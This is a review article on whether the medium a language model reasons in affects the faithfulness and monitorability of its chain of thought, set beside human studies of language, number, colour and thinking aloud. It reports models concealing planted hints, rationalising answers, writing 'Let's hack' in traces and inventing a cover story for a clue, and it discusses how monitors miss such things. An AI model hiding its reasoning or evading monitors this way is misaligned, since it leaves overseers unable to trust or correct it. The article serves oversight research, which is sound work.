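# Does the medium a model reasons in change how faithful and how monitorable its reasoning is?

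## What a reasoning medium is and what overseers want from it

A reasoning medium is the form in which a language model expresses the steps between a question and its answer. Most current models work through hard problems in English or another human language before they reply. They can also use program code, equations or logical notation, and researchers have built models that do part of the work in internal numbers that never become text. Engineers care about the choice because it may change how often the answer is right. People who oversee AI systems also care because the written steps are one of the few places where they can look for signs that a model is cheating or planning harm.

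### Why written steps help a model compute

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this loop can compute in a transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models in use. A chain of thought (CoT) is the series of steps a model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) popularized the technique by showing that large models produce such steps when the prompt contains a few worked examples.

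Write x for the question, c₁ to c_T for the tokens of the chain, and y for the answer. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, give the probability of the whole output as a product, which for a one-token answer comes to:

p(c, y | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_T | x, c₁ … c_{T−1}) × p(y | x, c₁ … c_T)

The most important factor is the last one, in which the answer depends on the question and on every token of the chain. The model can therefore use anything it has written down in later computation. The formula does not require the chain to be in English or to be true.

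Writing out reasoning helps because it lets a model do more operations in sequence. In one pass through its layers, a model can do only as many operations in a row as it has layers, however long the question is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth and precision that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems that very shallow parallel circuits can solve. With T written steps, the same transformer can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small models on tasks where each step needs the previous step's result, such as squaring a number repeatedly. Shallow models succeeded only when they used a chain of thought.

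Many questions don't involve such a sequence, and writing out steps may not help the model answer them. Ferreira and colleagues trained versions of the same one-billion-parameter model with and without written steps. On grade-school maths, the version with steps got 61.9% right and the version without got 25.5%. On commonsense questions, the version with steps did worse, with 62.9% against 68.3%.

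### One problem in several media

Suppose that John writes 20 pages a day and has three books to finish, each 400 pages long. How many days does he need? In English prose, a model might write:

> Three books of 400 pages make 1,200 pages. At 20 pages a day, 1,200 pages take 60 days.

As bare equations:

```
3 * 400 = 1200
1200 / 20 = 60
```

As a Python program:

```
pages = 3 * 400
days = pages / 20
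print(days)
```

And in a logic-like notation:

```
books(john, 3).
pages_per_book(400).
pages_per_day(john, 20).
days(P, D) :- books(P, B), pages_per_book(L),
              pages_per_day(P, R), D is B * L / R.
?- days(john, D).
```

The first three lines are facts. The rule defines D, the number of days person P needs, as books times pages per book divided by pages per day. The last line is a query for John's D.

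A model can also write only "The answer is 60", in which case any multiplying and dividing it does happens inside its layers. Ferreira and colleagues, who use John's books as their example, point out that a model with latent reasoning, which feeds internal vectors back into itself instead of words, prints the same sentence. Someone reading the output could not tell which kind of model wrote it.

The prose and the equations contain the numbers 1,200 and 60, but the Python and the logic don't, so something still has to calculate them.

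### Medium, executor and reader

That something is the executor, meaning whatever turns a trace (any record of intermediate reasoning, in any medium) into an answer. For the prose, the executor is the model, which continues from its own words. For the Python, it can be an interpreter, which runs the program and prints 60.0, or the model, which reads the program back and works out in text what it would print.

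*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the medium from the effect of what executes the reasoning. Earlier comparisons changed both at once by comparing prose that a model reasons through with code that a computer runs. Tong and colleagues added a third case, code that the model only simulates, and found that nearly all of code's advantage on their tasks came from the interpreter. In *Logic-LM* (2023), the model does even less of the work itself. It translates a question into symbolic notation, and a deterministic solver derives the answer. The paper calls such reasoning faithful as long as the translation is correct, which is a big assumption. If the question says 400 pages per book and the model writes 40, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong number and return 6 days. The trace also doesn't show why the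 model translated the question as it did.

How easily a trace can be monitored also depends on who reads it. A programmer can easily follow reasoning written in Python, but a non-programmer may not, and prose in Swahili is useless to someone who can't read the language. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) lower a trace's score if its language differs from the prompt's, because they assume that the first person to check a model's output is the person who wrote the prompt. An AI reader might understand the trace well, so they treat their human-centred scores as a lower bound on monitorability.

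Readers may also see different versions of a model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the raw trace, the summary that a company may release in its place, and the explanation shown to the user. A summary can drop the hesitation and backtracking that a checker would most want to see. Two studies of "English reasoning" may therefore have examined quite different kinds of text.

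### Four properties, and how they come apart

Accuracy is how often the final answer is right. Faithfulness is how closely the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow the trace. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a specified property of the model's behaviour from what it is shown. The monitor can be a person, model or classifier.

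Li, Ma and colleagues count a reasoning step as faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding helps cause the output. Emmons and colleagues concede that nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it.

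Readable traces can be unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, a model estimated the books at about 800 and 700 pages and answered yes. When asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer, it estimated *The Great Hunt* at about 600 pages and again answered yes. Each trace is easy to follow, but the model changed its page estimate to fit the answer, which suggests that the comparison did not determine the answer.

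A model can give a right answer with a trace that omits where the answer came from. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted hints, some of them correct, in only 25% of the cases where it used them. DeepSeek R1 mentioned them in 39%. John's 6 days is the reverse case, a wrong answer that the solver derived entirely from the trace.

A model can also reach a correct answer through invalid steps. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic maths problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces passed every check of grammar and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities in a step. The researchers note that this does not measure faithfulness, since a model may write down a sound internal computation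 badly.

Legibility and accuracy can also conflict. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating intermediate tokens as thoughts, describes a question-answering experiment in which the traces people found easiest to follow did not give comparable accuracy. The commonsense result above also shows that greater accuracy does not guarantee monitorability, since the more accurate model left no readable trace.

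For oversight, the most useful distinction is between faithfulness and monitorability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), an automated detector that saw the reasoning trace but not the clue caught 99.3% of the cases where a model used the clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the honest solutions. It did almost as well on simple clues, which the models often failed to acknowledge. METR shows how this is possible with a made-up example. The clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then wonders what 16 plus 7 might be. The dream is a lie, but the arithmetic reveals that the model used the clue. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the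 clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more.

A monitor can also miss errors that are written out plainly in the reasoning trace. Li, Ma and colleagues had a jury of three AI models grade another model's analyses of possible security holes in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer. For the main model, it matched the human grades 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. In one case, the jury accepted a clearly written argument that stray null characters would make a program reserve too little memory. The argument was wrong because the functions involved all stop at the same null character. There was some evidence, on the edge of statistical significance, that the model's internal representation of "finding a vulnerability" influenced the model's verdicts, so the trace may have been partly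 faithful as well as legible, even though this jury could not grade it reliably.

### The case for reasoning in human language, and why it is fragile

In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere argued for reading models' reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They point out that developers train reasoning models with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result and leaves the form of the reasoning free. A reply has to look helpful and harmless, but the chain of thought only has to be useful, so it may contain things that training discourages in the reply, including an intention to misbehave. Researchers had already found models writing "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" in their traces.

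The paper gives two reasons to expect more of this. The first is propensity, since models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. The second and stronger reason is necessity. Information in a transformer moves only upward through the layers, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. If the most serious misbehaviour needs long planning, some of that planning should appear there.

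But the necessity argument does not depend on the medium, because the proof by Li, Liu and colleagues requires tokens but not any particular kind. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle use words with private meanings that nobody can decode. In their account, the text stays readable because models learn from vast amounts of human writing and continue to use words roughly as people do.

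Experiments with small models suggest that a model needs its written reasoning for hard problems but not for easy ones. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces taken from different problems. It still solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, evidently without help from what it wrote, but it got only about 20% right at fifteen operations, compared with 98.8% for a model trained on proper traces. Another model, trained on traces with 10% of the material shuffled, matched the properly trained model even on problems harder than any in its training, though none of its traces passed the checker. A model can apparently benefit fully from a trace that doesn't read as a sound argument. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports the stronger result that models trained on traces unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar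 tasks. This fits poorly with the drop at fifteen operations, but the tasks differ, and how much a trace's content matters probably depends on the task.

Korbak and colleagues use the word "fragile" in their paper's subtitle because readable reasoning could be lost in four ways. More outcome-based training could let the text drift away from ordinary English, since nothing in the reward favours English. Developers could train directly on the chain of thought, to make it shorter or more presentable, and so teach models to write what looks good. Training pressure on the final reply could also affect the chain, because the same weights produce both. And new architectures could move long reasoning into internal vectors, so models would no longer need to write it out. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train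 and release, which could mean going back to an earlier version of a model.

They acknowledge that a clean trace is weak evidence of safety whenever the model could have done the bad reasoning silently, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning. OpenAI has since stated that its GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

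### The question in testable form

To test whether the medium matters, an experimenter can keep the model, the problems, the executor and the reader the same, change only the medium, and measure three things. The first is the share of right answers. The second is how often the answer changes when the experimenter cuts or corrupts the trace. The third is how much better a given monitor detects a given misbehaviour with the trace than without it. Davies and Bearman also insist on this last comparison, since a trace that adds nothing to watching a model's actions is not worth protecting.

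The three need not change together. Corrupting a Python program that an interpreter runs will usually change its output, whether or not a reader would have noticed a problem in the program. If none of the three changes when a model reasons in Swahili or code instead of English, overseers can focus on whether the model writes down its reasoning at all rather than on which language it uses.

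## Human experiments on language, notation and thinking aloud

Psychologists tested whether language and notation affect human thinking long before models could reason in different languages or in code. Their results suggest where changing the medium is likely to matter, and their disputes show how easily an experimenter can mistake something else for an effect of language.

### Determinism and relativity

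The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf argued in the 1930s that people's languages shape how they understand the world. Researchers now distinguish two forms of his idea. The strong form, linguistic determinism, holds that a language limits what its speakers can think, so people without a word for a concept may be unable to form the concept. The weak form, linguistic relativity, holds only that a language makes some distinctions more habitual or easier to remember.

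Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, divides linguistic determinism into two questions: whether one language has terms that cannot be translated into another, and, if so, whether that gap stops speakers of the other language from having the concept. He sets aside technical words like "quark", since people spoke English before physicists needed the word. Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, adopts the conclusion of a 2010 review by the psychologists Phillip Wolff and Kevin Holmes. They found no support for the idea that language determines the basic categories of thought, but they did find that language can make some distinctions hard to avoid and can help with some kinds of thinking.

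Comparing speakers of two languages is a weak test of either claim, because the groups usually also differ in schooling and in how used they are to being tested. Researchers therefore use verbal interference, in which people do the main task while also doing a second one that occupies their language, such as repeating a news broadcast. If a difference between the groups disappears under verbal interference but remains under an equally distracting non-verbal task, people were probably using language during the main task. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* points out that this use of language need not be deliberate.

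### Colour: two Russian words for blue

Russian has no single everyday word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether this distinction makes Russian speakers quicker to tell lighter and darker blues apart. They recruited 26 native Russian speakers and 24 native English speakers around Boston and analysed data from 21 in each group. Each person saw a blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the two matched it. All three squares stayed in view, so participants had almost nothing to remember.

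When the two lower squares were close in shade, Russian speakers took 1.164 seconds on average if the colours had different Russian names and 1.288 seconds if they had the same name, an advantage of 124 milliseconds. The advantage was about the same when they had to keep a pattern of shaded squares in mind. It disappeared when they silently rehearsed an eight-digit number. They were then 64 milliseconds slower on the differently named pairs, though that reversal was not statistically significant. Russian speakers showed no advantage when the shades were further apart, and English speakers, who drew the line between light and dark blue in almost the same place, showed none in any condition.

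Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers were using the colour names during the task itself. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their vision around that boundary, rehearsing digits should not have removed the advantage. However, without interference, Russian speakers were less accurate on the differently named close pairs, at 87% against 93%, so they may have gained some speed by being less careful. The researchers argued from further analyses that this could not explain the main effect.

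*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) did not find the advantage. The first experiment compared 17 Russian speakers with 18 controls at the University of Aberdeen, using 40 trials for each pair of colours instead of the four used by Winawer and colleagues. Russian speakers were slower overall, but whether a pair crossed the boundary made no detectable difference. A second, preregistered experiment with 20 Russian speakers in Moscow gave the same result for the two blues.

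Martinovic and colleagues suggest that the original effect came from brightness. Dark blues are harder to tell apart, and people who respond slowly show larger differences between easy and hard pairs. The Russian speakers in Boston were slow, averaging 1.085 seconds against 0.734 in Aberdeen, so difficult dark pairs could have inflated their times for colours with the same name. This doesn't readily explain why rehearsing digits removed the advantage but remembering a pattern did not, and Martinovic and colleagues ran no interference condition. Their monitor could show only 15 of the original 20 blues, and only 11 of their 18 controls had English as a first language. In one of several follow-up analyses, which fixed the boundary at the same shade for everyone, responses at the boundary were slightly faster.

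The effect on colour perception is therefore uncertain, and small if it exists. The evidence is more consistent for colour memory. According to *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, people who see a colour briefly and then pick it out from a pair generally do better when their language has different names for the two. English speakers do better when one colour is green and the other is blue, and speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, do better when the two colours have different Berinmo names.

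### Number: matching, remembering and counting

Number is a better test of determinism, because some languages have very few number words and psychologists know fairly well what people can do without them. Infants and many animals can track up to three or four objects exactly and estimate larger quantities. Researchers can recognize estimation by its errors, because the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean) stays the same as the quantity grows. If the coefficient is 0.15, the standard deviation is about 0.6 for a target of 4 and about 1.5 for a target of 10. When people count and occasionally slip, the coefficient falls as the quantity grows.

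Gordon asked Pirahã people in the Brazilian Amazon to lay out batteries to match the number of objects he showed them. He had seven participants, and most of the data came from four men. They did well with two or three objects. On the simplest task, copying a line of batteries that stayed in view, their accuracy for larger quantities was about 75%. It fell much further when they had to turn the line through a right angle or saw the objects for only a second. Their average answers were close to the targets, with a coefficient of variation of about 0.15, so they evidently understood the tasks and were estimating. Gordon concluded that this was a rare case of strong linguistic determinism.

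Frank, Everett and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008). To check the vocabulary, they first asked Pirahã speakers to describe a set of spools of thread as it grew or shrank. When the set grew, speakers used *hói* only for one spool, which is why earlier researchers had translated it as "one". When the set shrank from ten, they used it for as many as six. The language appears to have no exact number words. The researchers then gave 14 adults matching tasks with spools and balloons. The participants were right on 54 of 56 trials when the spools were lined up in view, but on 24 of 56 when the spools were hidden before they answered.

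A person can succeed at the visible task without knowing how many spools there are, by putting one balloon beside each spool. But they must understand that one balloon too many makes the match wrong. Frank and colleagues inferred that the Pirahã have the idea of exact equality but lack a tool for carrying an exact quantity across time or space. They call number words a "cognitive technology", meaning an invention that helps people store and manipulate quantities.

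Everett and the linguist Keren Madora then tested 14 other Pirahã adults with the same materials. Scores on the hidden and turned lines exactly matched those from Frank and colleagues' study, but participants were right on only 32 of 56 trials with the objects in view. Everett suggests that Frank and colleagues found higher scores on this task because, unknown to them, Madora had been teaching people in the village they visited to count with newly invented number words. He can't be certain that this caused the difference. If it did, the best evidence against determinism comes from people who had started to learn the words. Still, the studies consistently show that people without number words make many errors when they have to remember a quantity.

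Frank and several of the same colleagues tested whether language is responsible. In Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012), *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, 35 English speakers around Boston did the Pirahã tasks while repeating radio news aloud, which was meant to keep them from using number words. In the hardest task, the experimenter dropped spools one at a time into a cup that the participant couldn't see into.

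| Position of the spools | Pirahã, Frank and colleagues in 2008 | Pirahã, Everett | English speakers repeating news, Frank and colleagues in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lined up in view | 96% | 57% | 91% |
| In view, at a right angle | 43% | 43% | 86% |
| Hidden after placement | 43% | 43% | 84% |
| Dropped into a cup | 33% | not run | 54% |

On the cup task, the English speakers made the pattern of errors that estimation produces. They did far better than the Pirahã on the turned and hidden lines, so losing number words for a few minutes evidently differs from growing up without them. The English speakers apparently improvised. Some reported trying to group the spools in their heads, and some occasionally tried to count despite the interference.

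In a second experiment, 15 people did the cup task and got 66% right when they repeated the news only while watching the spools go in, and 87% when they repeated it only while answering. Language was most useful for turning what they saw into a number they could remember. The third experiment tested whether any distraction would do as much harm. For each of 24 students, the researchers adjusted a verbal and a spatial memory task until both disrupted an unrelated visual search equally. The students then scored 72% on the number task under verbal interference and 86% under spatial. Their errors looked like estimation only under verbal interference.

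Brian Butterworth and colleagues reported in 2008 that children who spoke Australian languages with few number words did as well on number tasks as English-speaking children. Frank and colleagues replied that the English-speaking children can't have been using their number words either, because they got fewer than half right on sums like 3 + 1.

Later work has moved away from comparing whole peoples. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested the Tsimane' of Bolivia. Their language can express large numbers, but they differ in how high they can count. On harder matching tasks, people switched from exact answers to estimates when quantities reached the highest number they could count to, or sooner. This comparison within one language and culture is stronger evidence than comparing Amazonian villagers with American students,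 although people who count higher may also have had more schooling. Da Silva Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, found that 12 speakers of Awetý performed about as well as 12 Portuguese speakers on quantities up to 20. With so few participants, a modest difference would be easy to miss, and the Awetý speakers all knew at least one other language.

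### Space: left and right, or north and south

The psycholinguist Stephen Levinson and his colleagues studied how languages differ in describing small-scale locations. A Dutch speaker might say that a cup is to the left of a plate. A speaker of Tzeltal in the Mexican highlands would more often say that it is uphill or downhill of the plate, terms that work much like compass directions. In the group's standard experiment, a participant memorizes a row of toy animals, turns around to face a second table and rebuilds the row there. If the animals were walking to the participant's right, the participant must choose between keeping them walking right and keeping their compass direction. In a 1998 comparison of many languages by Pederson, Danziger and colleagues, people's choices generally followed the way they talked. Dutch speakers mostly kept the animals walking right, while Tzeltal speakers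 mostly kept the compass direction.

Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman replied in *Turning the Tables* (2002) that the surroundings could explain this. They ran versions of the task with American students and shifted the students' choices by changing the landmarks in view. Levinson and colleagues answered the same year that a toy landmark on the table lets people think "towards the pond", which differs from using a compass direction. They also said that further experiments supported their original reading.

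The instruction to make the row "the same" has two correct answers, which causes much of the trouble. A participant's choice shows a preference, or a guess about what the experimenter wants, but not what the participant can do. In 2011 Li, Gleitman and two colleagues gave Tzeltal speakers spatial problems with only one right answer. The participants solved problems that depended on their own left and right at least as well as the other problems. This counts against linguistic determinism about space, but it leaves open whether language helps form the habit.

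### Deciding in a foreign language

Bilingual people allow a cleaner comparison, since an experimenter can randomly assign the language each person uses for a task. In *The Foreign-Language Effect* (2012), Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An gave American students of Japanese a well-known problem about choosing between two medicines for a deadly disease, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. In English, nearly 80% chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 47% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. In Japanese, about 40% chose it either way.

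Keysar and colleagues propose that using a foreign language creates emotional distance. Another of their experiments counts against the alternative explanation that people understand less and answer more at random, which would also weaken the effect of the wording. They offered students of Spanish a series of favourable bets with real money. The students accepted 54% of the bets in English and 71% in Spanish, whereas more random answers would have moved the figure towards 50%.

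Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) found a similar shift in moral judgement. The share of people willing to push a man off a footbridge to save five others rose from 20% in their native language to 33% in a foreign one. Later meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues (2021) and Del Maschio and colleagues (2022) support a modest effect on some kinds of decision. The effect doesn't extend to every bias. Vives and colleagues (2018) found that using a foreign language did not stop people from judging a decision by its outcome.

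Even these experiments can't easily separate the effect of Japanese from the effect of speaking it imperfectly, because people are slower and less fluent in a foreign language and may have learned it in a classroom.

### Notation

Notation can make a bigger practical difference than language, because it changes which parts of a calculation a person can do by looking at the page. Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman analysed this in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995). In the Arabic numeral 30, the shape of the 3 gives the digit and its position gives the power of ten. The ancient Greeks wrote 3, 30 and 300 as three different letters, so a reader had to get both from the letter's shape.

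To multiply 30 by 20 in Arabic numerals, a person needs to know that 3 times 2 is 6 and can then count the zeros to get 600. In Greek numerals, the problem is λ times κ and the answer is χ. These symbols don't show the connection to 3 times 2, so the person must either memorize another fact or work out the digits and powers of ten mentally.

How easy a notation is to use depends on the operation. To add XXIII and XII, a person can put all the symbols together, giving XXX and five I's, then swap the five I's for a V to get XXXV. They don't need to know sums like 3 + 2, as they would with Arabic numerals. But Roman numerals have no columns to line up, so long multiplication is much harder to lay out on paper.

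Zhang and Norman had tested the principle a year earlier in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*. They gave people versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving objects of different sizes under strict rules. In one version the objects were oranges, and people had to remember the rules. In another they were full cups of coffee, and some illegal moves would have spilled the coffee, so people had fewer rules to keep in mind. The puzzles had the same underlying structure, but people solved the coffee version faster and with fewer errors.

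### Explaining a choice and thinking aloud

Whether people can report their own reasoning is a separate question from whether language helps them reason. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) argued that people often can't say what caused their behaviour. In its best-known example, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%). When asked why they chose as they did, none mentioned position, and almost all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

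Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour using general beliefs about why anyone would act that way. Their evidence was that people's explanations were much like the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. An explanation can therefore be right because the speaker guessed well, even if they didn't observe their own thinking.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a verbal report depends on what the experimenter asks for and when. In their account, people can report what they are paying attention to at the moment, such as the partial sum they are holding in mind. They can't report processes that never reach attention, and if someone asks them why they did something, they have to infer an answer. The shoppers asked about the stockings had to do this, because no single shopper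 could have noticed an effect of position that appears only when many shoppers are compared. Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people to say their thoughts aloud as they work, without explaining them.

This account predicts that thinking aloud should leave performance unchanged, because people only voice what is already in their minds, but that having to explain each step should change it. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested both predictions in a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than people who worked in silence. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

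The result supports thinking aloud as a research method, since speaking doesn't seem to disturb the thinking being recorded. But the result doesn't show that the record is complete. A person could voice every thought they were aware of and still leave out whatever decided the answer, as the shoppers would have done if they had talked while choosing.

### Does thinking need language at all?

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024) that most thinking doesn't run on language. They point first to people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) described three such men who could no longer tell "the lion killed the man" from "the man killed the lion" but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets.

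Brain imaging gives similar results. The areas that respond when people read or listen to sentences respond little when they do sums or solve logic problems. Anna Ivanova and colleagues found in 2020 that even understanding computer code depends mainly on other areas. People can also have fluent language but serious difficulty reasoning. Some researchers also argue that languages look well designed for communication, for instance because common words tend to be short.

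One reply is that adults with aphasia had already learned arithmetic with the help of language, so their abilities show what a trained brain can do without language, but not whether it could have learned the skill without number words. The Tsimane' results suggest that it could not for large exact numbers. Another reply is that losing language does impair some tasks. Juliana Baldo and colleagues (2005) found that people with worse aphasia did worse on a test of discovering and switching sorting rules, and that healthy people did worse when they had to keep repeating a syllable. The correlation among patients is weaker evidence than the interference result, because damage that affects language may also affect neighbouring areas.

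In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers had proposed, more ambitiously, that people use language to combine information from otherwise separate mental systems. He relied partly on experiments in which adults who were repeating speech had trouble combining the shape of a room with the colour of a wall to find a hidden object.

Most of this evidence is compatible with Fedorenko and colleagues' main claim. People can reason without words, but they also use words for particular tasks, especially when they need to keep exact information in mind. Fedorenko and Gibson co-wrote the 2008 Pirahã paper, which already presented this view.

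### What to test in models

Building on the number experiments, an experimenter could vary how much a model has to carry from one step to the next. If a medium works as a store for intermediate results, changing it should matter little on problems the model can answer in one pass and more on problems with many dependent steps. The experimenter could also use the interference method, making the model fill the space before its answer with unrelated text, and compare this with a second restriction that lowers the model's accuracy equally on some unrelated task. Without that comparison, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the model was distracted.

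The foreign-language studies show why comparisons between languages need to account for fluency, since a model that reasons worse in Swahili may simply have seen less Swahili in training. Ambiguous tasks, such as the animals in a row, pose another problem, because a model that answers differently in two languages may have interpreted the question differently but reasoned equally well in both. Tests of notation need to examine one operation at a time.

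Experiments on faithfulness should separate what a model writes before its answer from any explanation it gives afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders are also a useful baseline. If a second model that sees only the question can guess the first model's stated reasons, those reasons are weak evidence about what the first model did.

None of the human results can replace these tests, because a person who stops talking can keep thinking silently for as long as the problem takes, while a standard transformer can't extend its computation without producing more tokens. Thinking aloud has almost no effect on people's accuracy, but written steps more than doubled a model's score on grade-school maths in the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues. People also have a sense of quantity and a visual system, both shared with other animals, that they can use when words fail, and we can't assume that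 a language model has equivalents.

A model can reproduce a human result for a different reason. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, people and models chose names for colours in English or Russian. The models received each colour only as a written code. GPT-4's choices differed between the two languages much as people's did. The model could have learned that pattern from Russian text about colours, so the match doesn't show whether it reasons differently in Russian.

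## How faithfulness and monitorability are measured

Researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by changing either the question or the trace. In a hint test, they add a suggested answer to the question and check whether the trace mentions it. In a perturbation test, they cut or corrupt the trace and check whether the answer changes. To test monitorability, they check whether a reader can tell from the trace what the model did. Researchers developed these tests mostly on ordinary prose, and some give misleading results when the trace takes a different form.

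### Hint tests

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced hint tests for chains of thought in 2023. They planted features in the prompt that pushed models towards particular answers, and the models' explanations failed to mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in the Anthropic study described earlier. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical procedure, which they go on to criticize:

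1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say A.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say C, and add a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Ask again, and keep the question only if the answer switches to C.
4. Check whether the new trace mentions the hint.

The score is the share of the kept cases in which the trace mentions the hint. If 40 answers switch and 10 of those traces mention the professor, the score is 25%. Zaman and Srivastava also tried putting the hint in metadata and marking the suggested option with black squares. In three small models, the traces omitted the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers, and for nearly all of them when the hint was in metadata or black squares.

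The third step assumes that the hint caused the switch. METR checked this by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 difficult science questions twice, without hints. Of the 52 questions it got wrong at first, it got 16 right on the second try. If the second prompt had contained a hint to the right answer, an experimenter would have counted those 16 as cases of using the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model may rule out some options before guessing. METR's own experiment therefore used maths problems with whole-number answers, which are very hard to guess.

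The fourth step depends on what counts as a mention. In *Lie to Me* (2026), software searches the trace for phrases like "professor said", and three AI models vote on the traces where it finds none. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared three such classifiers on 10,276 cases and found that the score depends on which classifier is used. A phrase search detects whether the words are there, while an AI judge can also consider whether the model relied on them. But Zaman and Srivastava's judge found only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint. It still agreed with their own labels 80% of the time because most traces didn't mention the hint. They repeated their main comparisons using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

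Researchers can also test for unfaithfulness without a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, like the pair about which of two novels is longer. A pair counts as unfaithful if the model does much worse on one version than the other and its errors follow a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. Passing this test is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it, and a model may fail because the new wording led it to recall different facts. The test is useful for comparing media because it doesn't require the trace to mention anything in particular.

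### Perturbation tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the trace. In the English solution to the problem about John's three books, where the answer is 60 days, an experimenter could cut the trace after "1,200 pages" and ask for the answer, or change 1,200 to 1,400 and let the model continue. If the model relies on the trace, the changed number should lead it to answer 70. If it still answers 60, it either didn't need the trace or corrected the error.

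Lanham and colleagues also replaced the trace with rows of dots, to test whether the model only needed the extra tokens for more computation. The dots did not improve accuracy. To test whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information, they had a model reword the trace, which made little difference.

Lanham and colleagues' results come from a 2023 model that wrote about four sentences per question, so they are weak evidence about current reasoning models. The full trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Larger models generally depended less on their traces, possibly because, as Lanham and colleagues suggested, these models could already answer more of the questions without them.

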